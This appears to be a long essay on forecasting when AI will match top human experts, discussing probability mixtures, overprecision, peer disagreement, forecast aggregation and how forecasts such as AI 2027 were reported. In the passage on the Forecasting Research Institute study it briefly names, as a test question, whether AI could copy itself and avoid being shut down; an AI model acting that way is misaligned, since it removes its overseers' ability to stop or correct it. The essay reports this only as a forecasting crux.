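The mixture has a median of 2034 and an 80% interval from spring 2028 to about 2073. The most likely single year is 2028, with an 11% chance of arrival.

Dropping either account changes the forecast a lot. Without the slow account, the late end of the interval moves from the 2070s to 2036. Without the fast one, the early end moves from 2028 to 2032, and the chance of arrival within three years falls from about one in four to one in thirty. Someone who reports only the spread of a single detailed model has left out the alternatives without saying so, the mistake that Soll and colleagues found.

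Averaging dates instead of probabilities understates the chance of early arrival, which was the reason for including the fast account. The two 10% dates average a little over three years, so a forecaster who used that average as the early end of the range would give earlier arrival only a 10% chance, while the mixture gives it 28%.

The weights given to the two accounts affect the estimated dates at least as much as anything within the accounts. If the fast account gets a quarter of the weight, the median is nearly 14 years and the 80% interval runs from 2.2 to 61 years. Raising its weight to three quarters lowers the median to 4.2 years and shifts the 80% interval to between 1.1 and 27 years. No data set determines the weights, so they have to come from judgments like those above about how closely software tasks resemble other work. Anyone who publishes a mixture should publish its weights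 too.

A forecaster may also allow for the possibility that it never happens, because of a permanent ban, a catastrophe or an obstacle nobody has foreseen. Giving that a 5% chance moves the median from 7.4 to 8.2 years, but it moves the 90% date from 47 years to 70. With a 10% chance, there is no 90% date. The late end of the range depends heavily on small probabilities that nobody can estimate well, so it deserves much less trust than the early end or the median.

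### Two published distributions

Kokotajlo has published a full probability distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which is almost exactly Question A. He is one of the best-known people who expect AI to advance quickly, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast progress. Yet his distribution, as Ord described it in March 2026, was very broad. The most likely single year was 2028, but he put only a 27% chance on AI reaching that level by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a one-in-five chance that the date falls outside that range.

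Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term. The table sets those figures beside the illustrative mixture.

| Arrival | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Equal mixture, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 18% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 27% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% | 42% |

The two forecasts have medians about four years apart, but each puts substantial probability on the current term and on the late 2030s or after. The main difference is that the mixture puts more probability on late dates. Kokotajlo has since changed his forecast. In April he and his colleagues moved their medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, and in November surprising new evidence led them to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues reported.

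Ord's own forecast ranges from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. But he is forecasting a different event, the arrival of AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were bad and is already doubling the pace of science and technology. This definition depends partly on AI's effects, so the difference in definitions alone could explain some of the eight years between his median and Kokotajlo's.

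People who publish whole distributions usually give ranges this wide. Ord notes that all the leading estimates Epoch AI collected in 2023 had 80% intervals at least fifty years wide. When a narrow forecast reaches the public, it is often because someone has quoted only the median or mode of a broad one.

### Testing for a range that is too narrow

The overprecision that Moore and Healy describe is easy to find in forecasts about AI. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to answer thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90% sure of. Carlini (2025) published the answers before any of the questions had come due, and the ranges were already too narrow to be right.

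Carlini asked readers what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100", but readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them can contain the result, whatever it is. Well-calibrated people can all miss on one question if its answer surprises everyone, but Carlini found the same overconfidence on all thirty questions. On unemployment, many readers gave 90% ranges that left out 4%, roughly the American rate at the time. Others thought that AI would finish in the bottom half of the contest, although a model already on sale could probably have done better.

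These readers chose to take part and may not be typical of people who forecast for a living. But they were interested in AI and knew they were giving 90% ranges. They included both enthusiasts and sceptics, and the sceptics were overprecise too.

A forecaster can check for the same fault without waiting for the outcome:

- Count both ends of the 80% interval in years from now, and divide the later by the earlier. For the illustrative narrow forecast, 2036 to 2045, that is 19 divided by 10, or 1.9. For Kokotajlo's it was about 25 or more, and for Ord's and the mixture about 33. A ratio below two for a distant date amounts to a claim of knowing the pace of progress far better than people who study it full time.
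- Imagine that the late end has passed and AI still can't do the work. If a believable explanation comes to mind straight away (the gains never spread beyond software, say), the range should probably extend further. Then imagine that it arrives a year before the early end.
- Remove the argument or model that the forecast depends on most, and see what range the others give. If there are no others, the range is too narrow.
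- Give 80% ranges for twenty things that will be known within a year, such as test scores, company revenues and time horizons. About four should miss. If ten do, ranges for the 2040s need to be much wider too.

The last of these tests needs patience, because early impressions can mislead. Cotra gave up on the January forecast for time horizons after seven weeks and guessed instead that they would exceed 100 hours at the end of the year. By November, the new guess looked less accurate than the old one.

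### When a wide range is just as careless

A range that is too wide is no more honest than one that is too narrow. A forecaster who responded to this evidence with "some time between next year and 2200" would never be wrong, but the answer would conceal what they believe, and nobody could learn anything from it.

A good scoring rule penalises a range both for being wide and for missing the outcome. For an 80% interval, statisticians often use the interval score, where lower is better. The forecaster gets one point for each year of width, plus ten points for each year by which the outcome falls outside the range. Making the late end a year later always adds one point, and it removes ten if AI arrives after the new date. This lowers the expected score only while the chance of such a late arrival is above one in ten, so the best late end is the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is 90% likely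 to have arrived. By the same reasoning, the best early end is the date by which they think it is 10% likely to have arrived.

Under this rule, if AI arrives in 2040, the narrow forecast scores 9 and the broad one, 2030 to 2075, scores 45. If AI arrives at the end of 2055, the narrow forecast misses by ten years and scores 109, while the broad one still scores 45. The narrow forecast scores better for any arrival between about spring 2033 and summer 2049. Because the broad range can score much worse in those years, forecasters should choose it only if they believe that earlier or later dates are quite likely. A forecast of "next year to 2200" scores 173 for any arrival in that range.

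Forecasters can check whether a range is wide for good reasons by translating it into claims that someone might reject. The mixture implies a 6% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive work by the end of 2027, and a 5% chance that it still won't have done so by the end of the century. A forecaster who finds either figure absurd should change the distribution, even if that narrows the range. People who say they have no idea when it will happen can often say whether it is more likely before 2035 or after 2060. The mixture gives 52% to the first and 15% to the second, and anyone with a firm opinion on that comparison knows more than a range of "next year to 2200" conveys.

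The range should also depend on the question. If someone gives the same wide range of dates for AI matching an average accountant, for AI matching the best experts in nearly every field, and for paid cognitive work falling by half, the range is probably wide because they were unwilling to think about the question. Matching the best experts should take longer than matching an average accountant. Paid cognitive work won't fall by half until employers and customers respond to AI, so the range for that should have a different shape, probably with a longer tail of late dates.

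A wide range can also become an excuse. Ord worries that a minister who hears that experts consider anything from 2 to 50 years credible will pick whichever date suits existing plans, since no one can rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts consider that credible too. Accepting the mixture's range means accepting both its 26% chance of arrival within three years, which is slightly higher than the volcano's, and its 42% chance of a wait of more than ten years.

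## Weighing the views of people who disagree

The illustrative mixture of a fast and a slow account gives a 58% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive work (Question A) within ten years. Suppose the forecaster who built this mixture learns that two other people, who know as much about AI, put the chance at 30% and 5%. It would be odd to ignore their estimates. But if the forecaster switched to one of them, nobody else would benefit from the reasoning behind the 58%.

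### Arguing for one number and betting on another

Forecasters can avoid this by keeping two estimates. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning alone. It can use other people's arguments, but it gives no weight to the fact that they hold an opinion. An all-things-considered view also takes into account other people's opinions and the limits of the person's own models. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis gives the example of someone whose own reasoning points to 80% but who believes 60% after taking account of their peers. Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, used the same distinction in posts from around 2017, according to EA Forum's *Independent impression*.

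Lewis thinks the independent impression is usually more helpful to publish, because other people can then combine opinions without counting any of them twice. Suppose three people would reach 60%, 20% and 20% on their own. The first announces 60%. The second averages that with their own 20% and announces 40%. The third averages both announcements with their own 20% and also gets 40%. The average of the three independent impressions is 33%. The first person's opinion counted for half of the last person's figure, instead of a third, because it was announced first.

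The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* has an example in which copying the best person makes a group worse. Five people each solve a logic problem and vote on the answer. The star of the team is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If everyone votes for their own answer, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If everyone copies the star, the team is right 90% of the time. So a weaker player who glimpses the star's answer should believe it, but still vote for their own. (With a much better star, copying would win.)

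When betting or making a decision, however, the forecaster wants the most accurate number available, whoever it came from. Someone can honestly say "my own reasoning gives 58%, but I'd bet at about 31%". They would mislead people only if they gave the 58% and let others think it was the figure they'd bet at.

### Should equally good judges meet in the middle?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who often split restaurant bills in their heads. They usually agree, and when they don't, each is right as often as the other. One evening, one friend gets a share of $43 and the other gets $45, and neither is more tired or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. Similarly,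 if two weather forecasters with equally good records study the same data, and one gives rain a 55% chance and the other 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that peers should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races by eye, and one of them decides to be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, that friend would have to conclude that they had been right about seventy times and were the better judge. Elga calls it absurd to reach this conclusion without learning who won any of the races.

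Lewis applies the idea to almost everything. On this view, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one peer, and nobody should be very confident of any answer when experts are divided.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving peers' views equal weight makes the evidence itself irrelevant. If one peer gives a claim 80% and the other gives it 20%, both have to move to 50%, even if their shared evidence clearly supports 20%. The rule can also turn two mistakes into a firm belief. If the evidence supports 30%, but one peer misreads it as 70% and the other as 90%, it is reasonable under the rule for both to settle on 80%.

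Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, is that a person should weigh the original evidence together with everyone's opinions about it, so nobody should ignore their peers. Kelly describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom say it is unsound. The mathematician should still become less sure. As more peers give independent opinions, those opinions come to outweigh the original evidence, and Kelly's advice becomes almost the same as Elga's.

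Philosophers still disagree about how far to move towards peers who hold a different view. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) defends moving towards them, after years of severe criticism that included an "obituary" for the idea. The dispute matters less for Question A than for the mathematician, because nobody has anything like a proof of when AI will match top experts. On Kelly's view, a forecaster who has read the evidence correctly may move less than halfway towards a peer who hasn't, but both will think they read it correctly. Either view calls for moving a fair distance.

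### Who counts as a peer on AI

Giving equal weight to the views of peers who disagree seems to leave people without opinions on anything controversial. Elga replies that people who disagree deeply rarely count each other as peers. For example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these things. However clever Beth is, Ann doesn't expect her to be right about abortion, so Ann has no reason to give Beth's view as much weight as her own.

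People who disagree about Question A are often in the same position. Someone who expects AI to match the experts by 2030 probably also thinks its success at programming will carry over to other work, while someone who expects it in 2070 probably doesn't. Each can count the other's view about programming as a second mistake. This makes it very easy to dismiss everyone with a different date, although Elga says equal weight still requires far more deference than most people show. It would be fairer to judge people on things outside the dispute, such as whether they know the evidence and are well calibrated on short-range questions. Plenty of people on both sides would pass that test, since accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with views about 2100.

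There is no obvious profession to defer to, either. Karnofsky pointed out in *AI Timelines* (2021) that the question draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and that no field of experts was devoted to it. He compared relying only on AI researchers to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers know part of the subject, but forecasting a technology is different from building it. A few small groups, such as Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, now specialise in forecasting AI, but people who do this work also disagree about dates.

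### What lasting disagreement shows

Ord bases his case for a broad forecast on disagreement among peers. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow range around either date has to think it very unlikely that the other side sees things more clearly, but among peers the other side does so half the time. Ord adds that these people come from different fields, so no one person can judge all of their evidence. He thinks mixing the 2023 forecasts of three experts, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, is a reasonable approach.

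A mixture of conflicting forecasts is broad even if each forecast is narrow. Suppose two peers have nine-year ranges, one centred on 2032 and the other on 2050. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right needs a range that covers most of both.

The argument assumes that people disagree because the evidence doesn't settle the matter, but they may be answering different questions. Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different events, so the fifteen years between their dates can't all be disagreement. Ord's threshold is loose too. Readers objected online that his examples of it, such as AI that could take over the world and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, could happen years apart. Ord thinks that people often just emphasise different parts of similar forecasts. For example, one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years and another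 says that ten to twenty years is more likely, but both statements are true of Ord's own distribution.

One side may also be better at forecasting. Decades of disagreement about whether the moon landings were real give us no reason to doubt them. Ord's argument works only if the people who disagree are roughly peers. For AI timelines, the best evidence that the two sides are peers is that nobody has found a track record that shows which side is right.

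Another reader accepted the argument but doubted that it changed much. This reader gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Taking other people's views into account widened the forecast slightly and moved its median somewhat later, but also raised the chance of very early arrival.

Despite these replies, Ord's argument still counts against a range as narrow as 2036 to 2045, but it doesn't show how wide the range should be. Treating every public statement as a rival answer to the same question would make the range too wide.

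### Two attempts to argue it out

If people disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should reduce the disagreement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how the organisers brought superforecasters and experts together for months and offered prizes for arguments that persuaded other participants. Hardly anyone changed their mind. The experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 (defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive), and the superforecasters gave it about 0.4%.

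The two groups mostly agreed on questions with good historical data, such as how far the climate would warm. They disagreed most about things that had never happened, which suggests that the disagreement came from a lack of evidence rather than poor judgment by either group.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, also blamed the format, saying that the organisers had spread everyone's attention over too many of the 59 questions. He thought that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as one more round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with one person who doubted that AI could ever understand causes, and that person probably had other doubts they never discussed. When the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, most of them still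 didn't want to change their forecasts.

By then the Forecasting Research Institute had begun a second attempt, with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports on eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, who worked together for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

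| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group (median) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's forecasts fell only slightly, and not all of that drop came from the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after GPT-4. The groups understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

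Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. AI's near-term effects on the economy, and its progress in many abilities, mattered even less to the two sides' views of the risk. In 2030 it will be clear which group made better short-range forecasts, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far people should trust that group about 2100.

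Readers of the study disagreed about what the failure to persuade anyone meant. One participant pointed out that the organisers had chosen the sceptics for their scepticism, so their reaction is weaker evidence about the arguments than the reaction of randomly chosen superforecasters would be. One of the sceptics replied that the result was still informative, because a long debate could have exposed holes in their early thinking.

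Both studies were about catastrophe, and the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't imply an equally wide gap over when AI will outperform people. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, an event close to Question A. They disagreed about when AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. People who agree about 2100 could still disagree by several decades about Question A, since one might expect it in 2035 and another in 2080.

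The two studies are better evidence that debate achieves little. But disagreements about dates may be easier to resolve than disagreements about risks, because every year brings new evidence about the pace of AI. Ord notes that between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and Erdil's moved earlier, which brought them closer together.

### Would deferring have made people too slow?

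In 2022, someone who foresaw AI's progress would have made their forecasts worse by averaging them with those of the tournament's participants. Suppose they gave AI a 40% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The average of the three is 17%. AI won gold, so the person's own forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the average gets 0.69 (lower is better).

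Training costs were another early sign that the superforecasters expected too little. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten reported that by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. The blog's author had given AI a 33% chance of causing extinction and lowered this only to 20–25% after reading the tournament's results. The author joked about following the example of the experts and superforecasters, who had refused to defer to each other. One reason for the small change was that the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, seemed weak.

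But the cases where deference did harm are easy to pick out in hindsight. In the same tournament, experts who were hopeful about green hydrogen or carbon capture would have been more accurate if they had moved their forecasts towards those of the superforecasters.

Deference does most harm when the whole crowd shares a mistake. Ord notes that the average forecast of the time left until AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Anyone who copied the site's forecast at the start of that period held a view that its own users soon abandoned, though it isn't yet certain that the shorter forecast is right. For a crowd to correct itself, someone has to disagree with it first, and people who publish only their all-things-considered views slow that correction. Karnofsky similarly doesn't see how a true idea could ever gain support if everyone ignored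 ideas that lacked an expert consensus.

### Combining three forecasts

The forecaster with the illustrative mixture now has three forecasts for Question A within ten years, 58%, 30% and 5%. If all three people seem equally good judges, the simplest method is to average the probabilities:

(58% + 30% + 5%) / 3 = 31%.

The other common method is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so 58%, 30% and 5% become 1.38, 0.43 and 0.053. Their natural logarithms are 0.32, −0.85 and −2.94, which average −1.16. Converting that back gives odds of about 0.31, or a probability of 24%.

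The methods differ because log-odds give more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. In the table, the first two forecasts stay at 58% and 30% while the third changes.

| Third forecast | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 24% |
| 1% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 8% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense when people have rival accounts of how AI will develop and one is probably about right, but nobody knows which. The fast and slow accounts were combined this way. Averaging log-odds makes sense when people broadly share an account but weigh the evidence a little differently, especially if they have shown that they can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Nobody has shown that they can do this for ten-year questions about AI, and overprecision is common, so 31% is the safer figure for Question A.

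Both methods can be too cautious when people have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If the two pieces are unrelated, someone who knows about both should multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. If both people read the same report, the forecast should stay at 75%.

Much of what AI forecasters know comes from the same few sources, so ten opinions are usually worth fewer than ten. There is a formula for the simplest case, in which everyone's errors are equally large and every pair of people has the same correlation r between their errors. The average of n such opinions is then only as accurate as the average of

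n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten opinions are worth 1.8 independent opinions, and even a thousand are worth less than two. With a correlation of 0.2, ten are worth 3.6. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of Question A, but many forecasters rely on METR's time horizons. If those turn out to be a poor guide to most office work, all of these forecasters will be wrong in the same direction.

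It helps to ask people for their main reason as well as their probability. Suppose eight forecasters extend the time-horizon trend and say 60%, while two start from how long large scientific goals usually take and say 10%. A plain average gives 50%, while averaging the two groups' averages gives 35%. The lower figure is better if the eight are only relying on the same chart. If each has checked separately whether the trend applies to other kinds of work, their agreement is stronger evidence, and the answer should be closer to 50%.

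## Stating the forecast in public

The forecaster in the running example now has a spread of dates, a pair of weights and two probabilities, one from their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. A newspaper or a meeting usually has room for only one sentence. Most people never learn what that sentence omits, and they may guess wrongly. Many people did so with a scenario that had a year in its title.

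### How *AI 2027* turned into a firm prediction

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By late 2026 the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and during 2027 AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at every task. The story has two endings, one in which the race to build stronger AI continues and one in which people slow it down.

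AI 2027 presents its story as a "best guess" that aims for accuracy. It also describes the story as only one of many possible futures, and says the leap AI makes during 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so that year's progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when he and his co-authors began the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The group still considered 2027 the most likely single year, but both men thought AGI would more likely than not arrive later.

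A story also needs details, and each one makes the whole story less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his coauthors chose what seemed most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in specifics they knew were improbable. They put the chance of an AI developing the particular goals in their story at perhaps 10% or 20%. Even if a story had only ten details, each independent and 80% likely, the chance of getting them all right would be about 11%.

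Readers took away a simpler forecast. In the week of publication, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported that the authors expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence within two to three years. This fairly summarized Kokotajlo's median but not Lifland's. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their mode and their medians somewhat later.

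The note didn't prevent further confusion. AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December, and *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* published similar stories. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the project published in early 2026, says some of the articles implied that the forecasters had been confident of 2027. Several also compared the old model with a figure from the new one, and presented that figure as Kokotajlo's view when it came from Lifland's settings.

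The table shows how much the choice of summary matters, using Kokotajlo's own forecasts for AGI.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode to mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median to median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Old mode to new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |

The journalists were right that the date had moved later, and two and a half years is a large change to make in nine months. They were wrong about the size of the change and about how sure the authors had been. The authors were partly to blame, since they had put a year in the title and, as they admit, hadn't reported their old medians very prominently. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of them says that they wrote to every publication and that only one replied, denying that its article contained any mistake. (The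 authors have since moved their dates earlier again, and Lifland and colleagues judged in 2026 that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.)

### One distribution, four sentences

The same thing can happen to any broad forecast. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "4 years" will understand it as "between 3 and 5 years". If people treat other dates the same way, they will allow about a year on either side. The table sums up the illustrative mixture for Question A, about AI matching top experts, in four ways. The last column gives the probability, under the mixture, of what a listener would expect from each summary.

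| What the forecaster says | What a listener probably expects | Chance that this happens |
|---|---|---|
| "The most likely year is 2028" | It will come between 2027 and 2029 | 27% |
| "My median is 2034" | It will come between 2033 and 2035 | 10% |
| "My 80% range is 2028 to 2073" | It could come at almost any time | 80% |
| "There's a 58% chance by the end of 2036" | It's a bit more likely than not within ten years | 58% |

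Here the median misleads listeners more than the mode does, although it is often the best single number for a forecaster to use. The median falls between the fast account and the slow one, in years that are not especially likely under either account. The chance of arrival in the median year, 2034, is about 3%.

Naming a year can also hurt forecasters' credibility once that year passes. Ord says that most people take it as the date from which they may complain that nothing has happened, rather than as the median academics might hope they hear. Many people heard about *AI 2027*, often from outlets that treated it as a precise prediction, so Ord expects some of them to dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, when 2027 passes.

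The interval is the most honest of the four sentences but the least informative. Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a smart policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord considers this a much better summary than "4 years", though he admits it undersells the forecast. It would also undersell the mixture, which gives a 34% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and a 22% chance of a wait until after 2050. Someone planning a pension or a degree could use both figures.

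Words without numbers are worse than any of the four. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to work out what probability Anthropic gave to its prediction. Some of the company's statements, such as those with "we expect", suggest more than 50%, while others suggest a different probability. In early 2027, people will be able to check whether the prediction came true, but not whether Anthropic was overconfident.

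### Why confident people get more attention

Forecasters may also overstate because they are rewarded for it. The best evidence comes from Tetlock's long study of political experts, which covered 82,361 predictions by 284 people (Begley, *Why pundits get things wrong*). Tetlock usually asked the experts to divide ten points of likelihood among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. They barely beat someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

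Begley reports that fame was the best predictor of an expert's accuracy, with the media's favorite experts doing worst. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who got little public attention.

The pattern is real but not very strong. In *Expert Political Judgment*, his 2005 book on the study, Tetlock reports that experts who tended to weigh one side against the other were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A correlation of 0.28 means that thinking style accounts for about 8% of the differences in prominence, so plenty of prominent experts must have been careful thinkers. Tetlock also thinks the influence runs both ways, since overconfident experts are easier to quote and may try harder to be quoted.

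In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock imagines a television show choosing between two guests. One confidently explains why there will be a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years. The other lists reasons for and against a coup and concludes that things will probably stay as they are. The show will book the first guest, although the second is probably the better forecaster.

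People who forecast dramatic change were especially overconfident. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* reviews ten-year forecasts of booms and disasters made between 1985 and 2005. On average, optimistic experts gave their scenarios a 65% chance and pessimistic experts gave theirs 70%. Only 15% of the optimistic scenarios and 12% of the pessimistic ones happened. If every forecast had matched its group's average, the Brier scores would have been 0.38 for the optimists and 0.44 for the pessimists, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50% (lower is better).

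Forecasts that AI will replace office workers are also dramatic, whether people offer them as promises or as warnings. That is a reason to be wary when a pundit confidently gives a date, but Tetlock's figures don't show that bold forecasts about AI are usually wrong. Todd found that the heads of AI companies, who are among the most prominent forecasters, were only slightly too optimistic about what AI would be able to do.

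### Do audiences really want certainty?

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers gave the chance that each of a series of stocks would go up. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than their accuracy justified. Both got the same number of the 24 stocks right, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The students thought this adviser knew more, and in one experiment they tended to think this adviser had been right more often.

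Price and Stone's students saw two advisers who both sounded sure of themselves and differed only in their numbers, so the result may not mean that a forecaster who wants to be heard should exaggerate. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) distinguished advisers who sound unsure from advice that is itself uncertain, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Many participants predicted the results of that day's sports games with advice based on betting markets.

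*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) reports that participants rated advisers lower when they began a prediction with "I am not sure, but I think" than when they said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win. But participants didn't mark advisers down for saying that the Cubs had a 57% chance, that the Cubs were more likely to win, or that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points in total. When they had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser said "probably".

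The two sets of results are consistent if people want an adviser who knows the subject, and judge this partly by how much they think anyone could know about it. People know that baseball games are hard to predict, so "57%" sounds expert. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* supports this explanation. In its experiments, people who thought more reflectively considered moderately confident forecasters more expert than highly confident ones, but the effect disappeared when the situation looked predictable. Forecasters could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as their confidence varied between predictions.

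None of these experiments tested forecasts decades ahead. The most relevant evidence on such forecasts comes from *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), which varied whether people could find out if an adviser was right. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then heard a fictional adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The confident advisers said they were about 95% sure on average, and the cautious ones about 30%. Some advisers of each kind were always right and others always wrong.

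In the first study, participants who learned the true weights gave their lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong, at 2.23, compared with 2.84 for those who were wrong but cautious. In a second study, participants who got no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate but only 60% of the way towards a cautious one's, and they couldn't tell good advisers from bad. Others could pay a small price to check, and confidence made them less likely to do so. About 53% of those with a cautious adviser checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

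A forecast about 2040 is like the condition without feedback, since nobody can check it for years. An overconfident forecaster can therefore gain influence for a long time before a mistake counts against them. An honest forecaster can still sound well informed by stating the probability plainly. "There's a 58% chance by the end of 2036" should be better received than "I'm not sure, but I think it'll probably happen by 2036".

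### What people inside an AI company expect

Listeners also have to consider who is speaking. In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues surveyed 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 American adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their own work by 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, gives the average answers as 75% of working time for staff and 28% for employed Americans. In addition, 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

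Staff may be better informed. They can use new models before the public does, and they have watched AI change their own work. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff say a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the usual time or less when they use it, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today, but staff seem to get more out of current models and to expect faster improvement.

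Some of the gap probably comes from differences in people's jobs rather than disagreement about AI. The question was about people's own jobs, and many people at an AI company write software, which AI does unusually well. A programmer who says 80% and a nurse who says 20% could have the same view of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

Self-selection must matter too, because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic. Lifland used to discount the views of people in AI for this reason, and in 2021 Lifland's median forecast for AI that would transform the world was about 2060. A year later, after badly underestimating AI's scores on two tests, Lifland moved the date to about 2050, and by January 2026 it was 2035. The 2035 date could still be wrong, but the history suggests that people can discount insiders too heavily.

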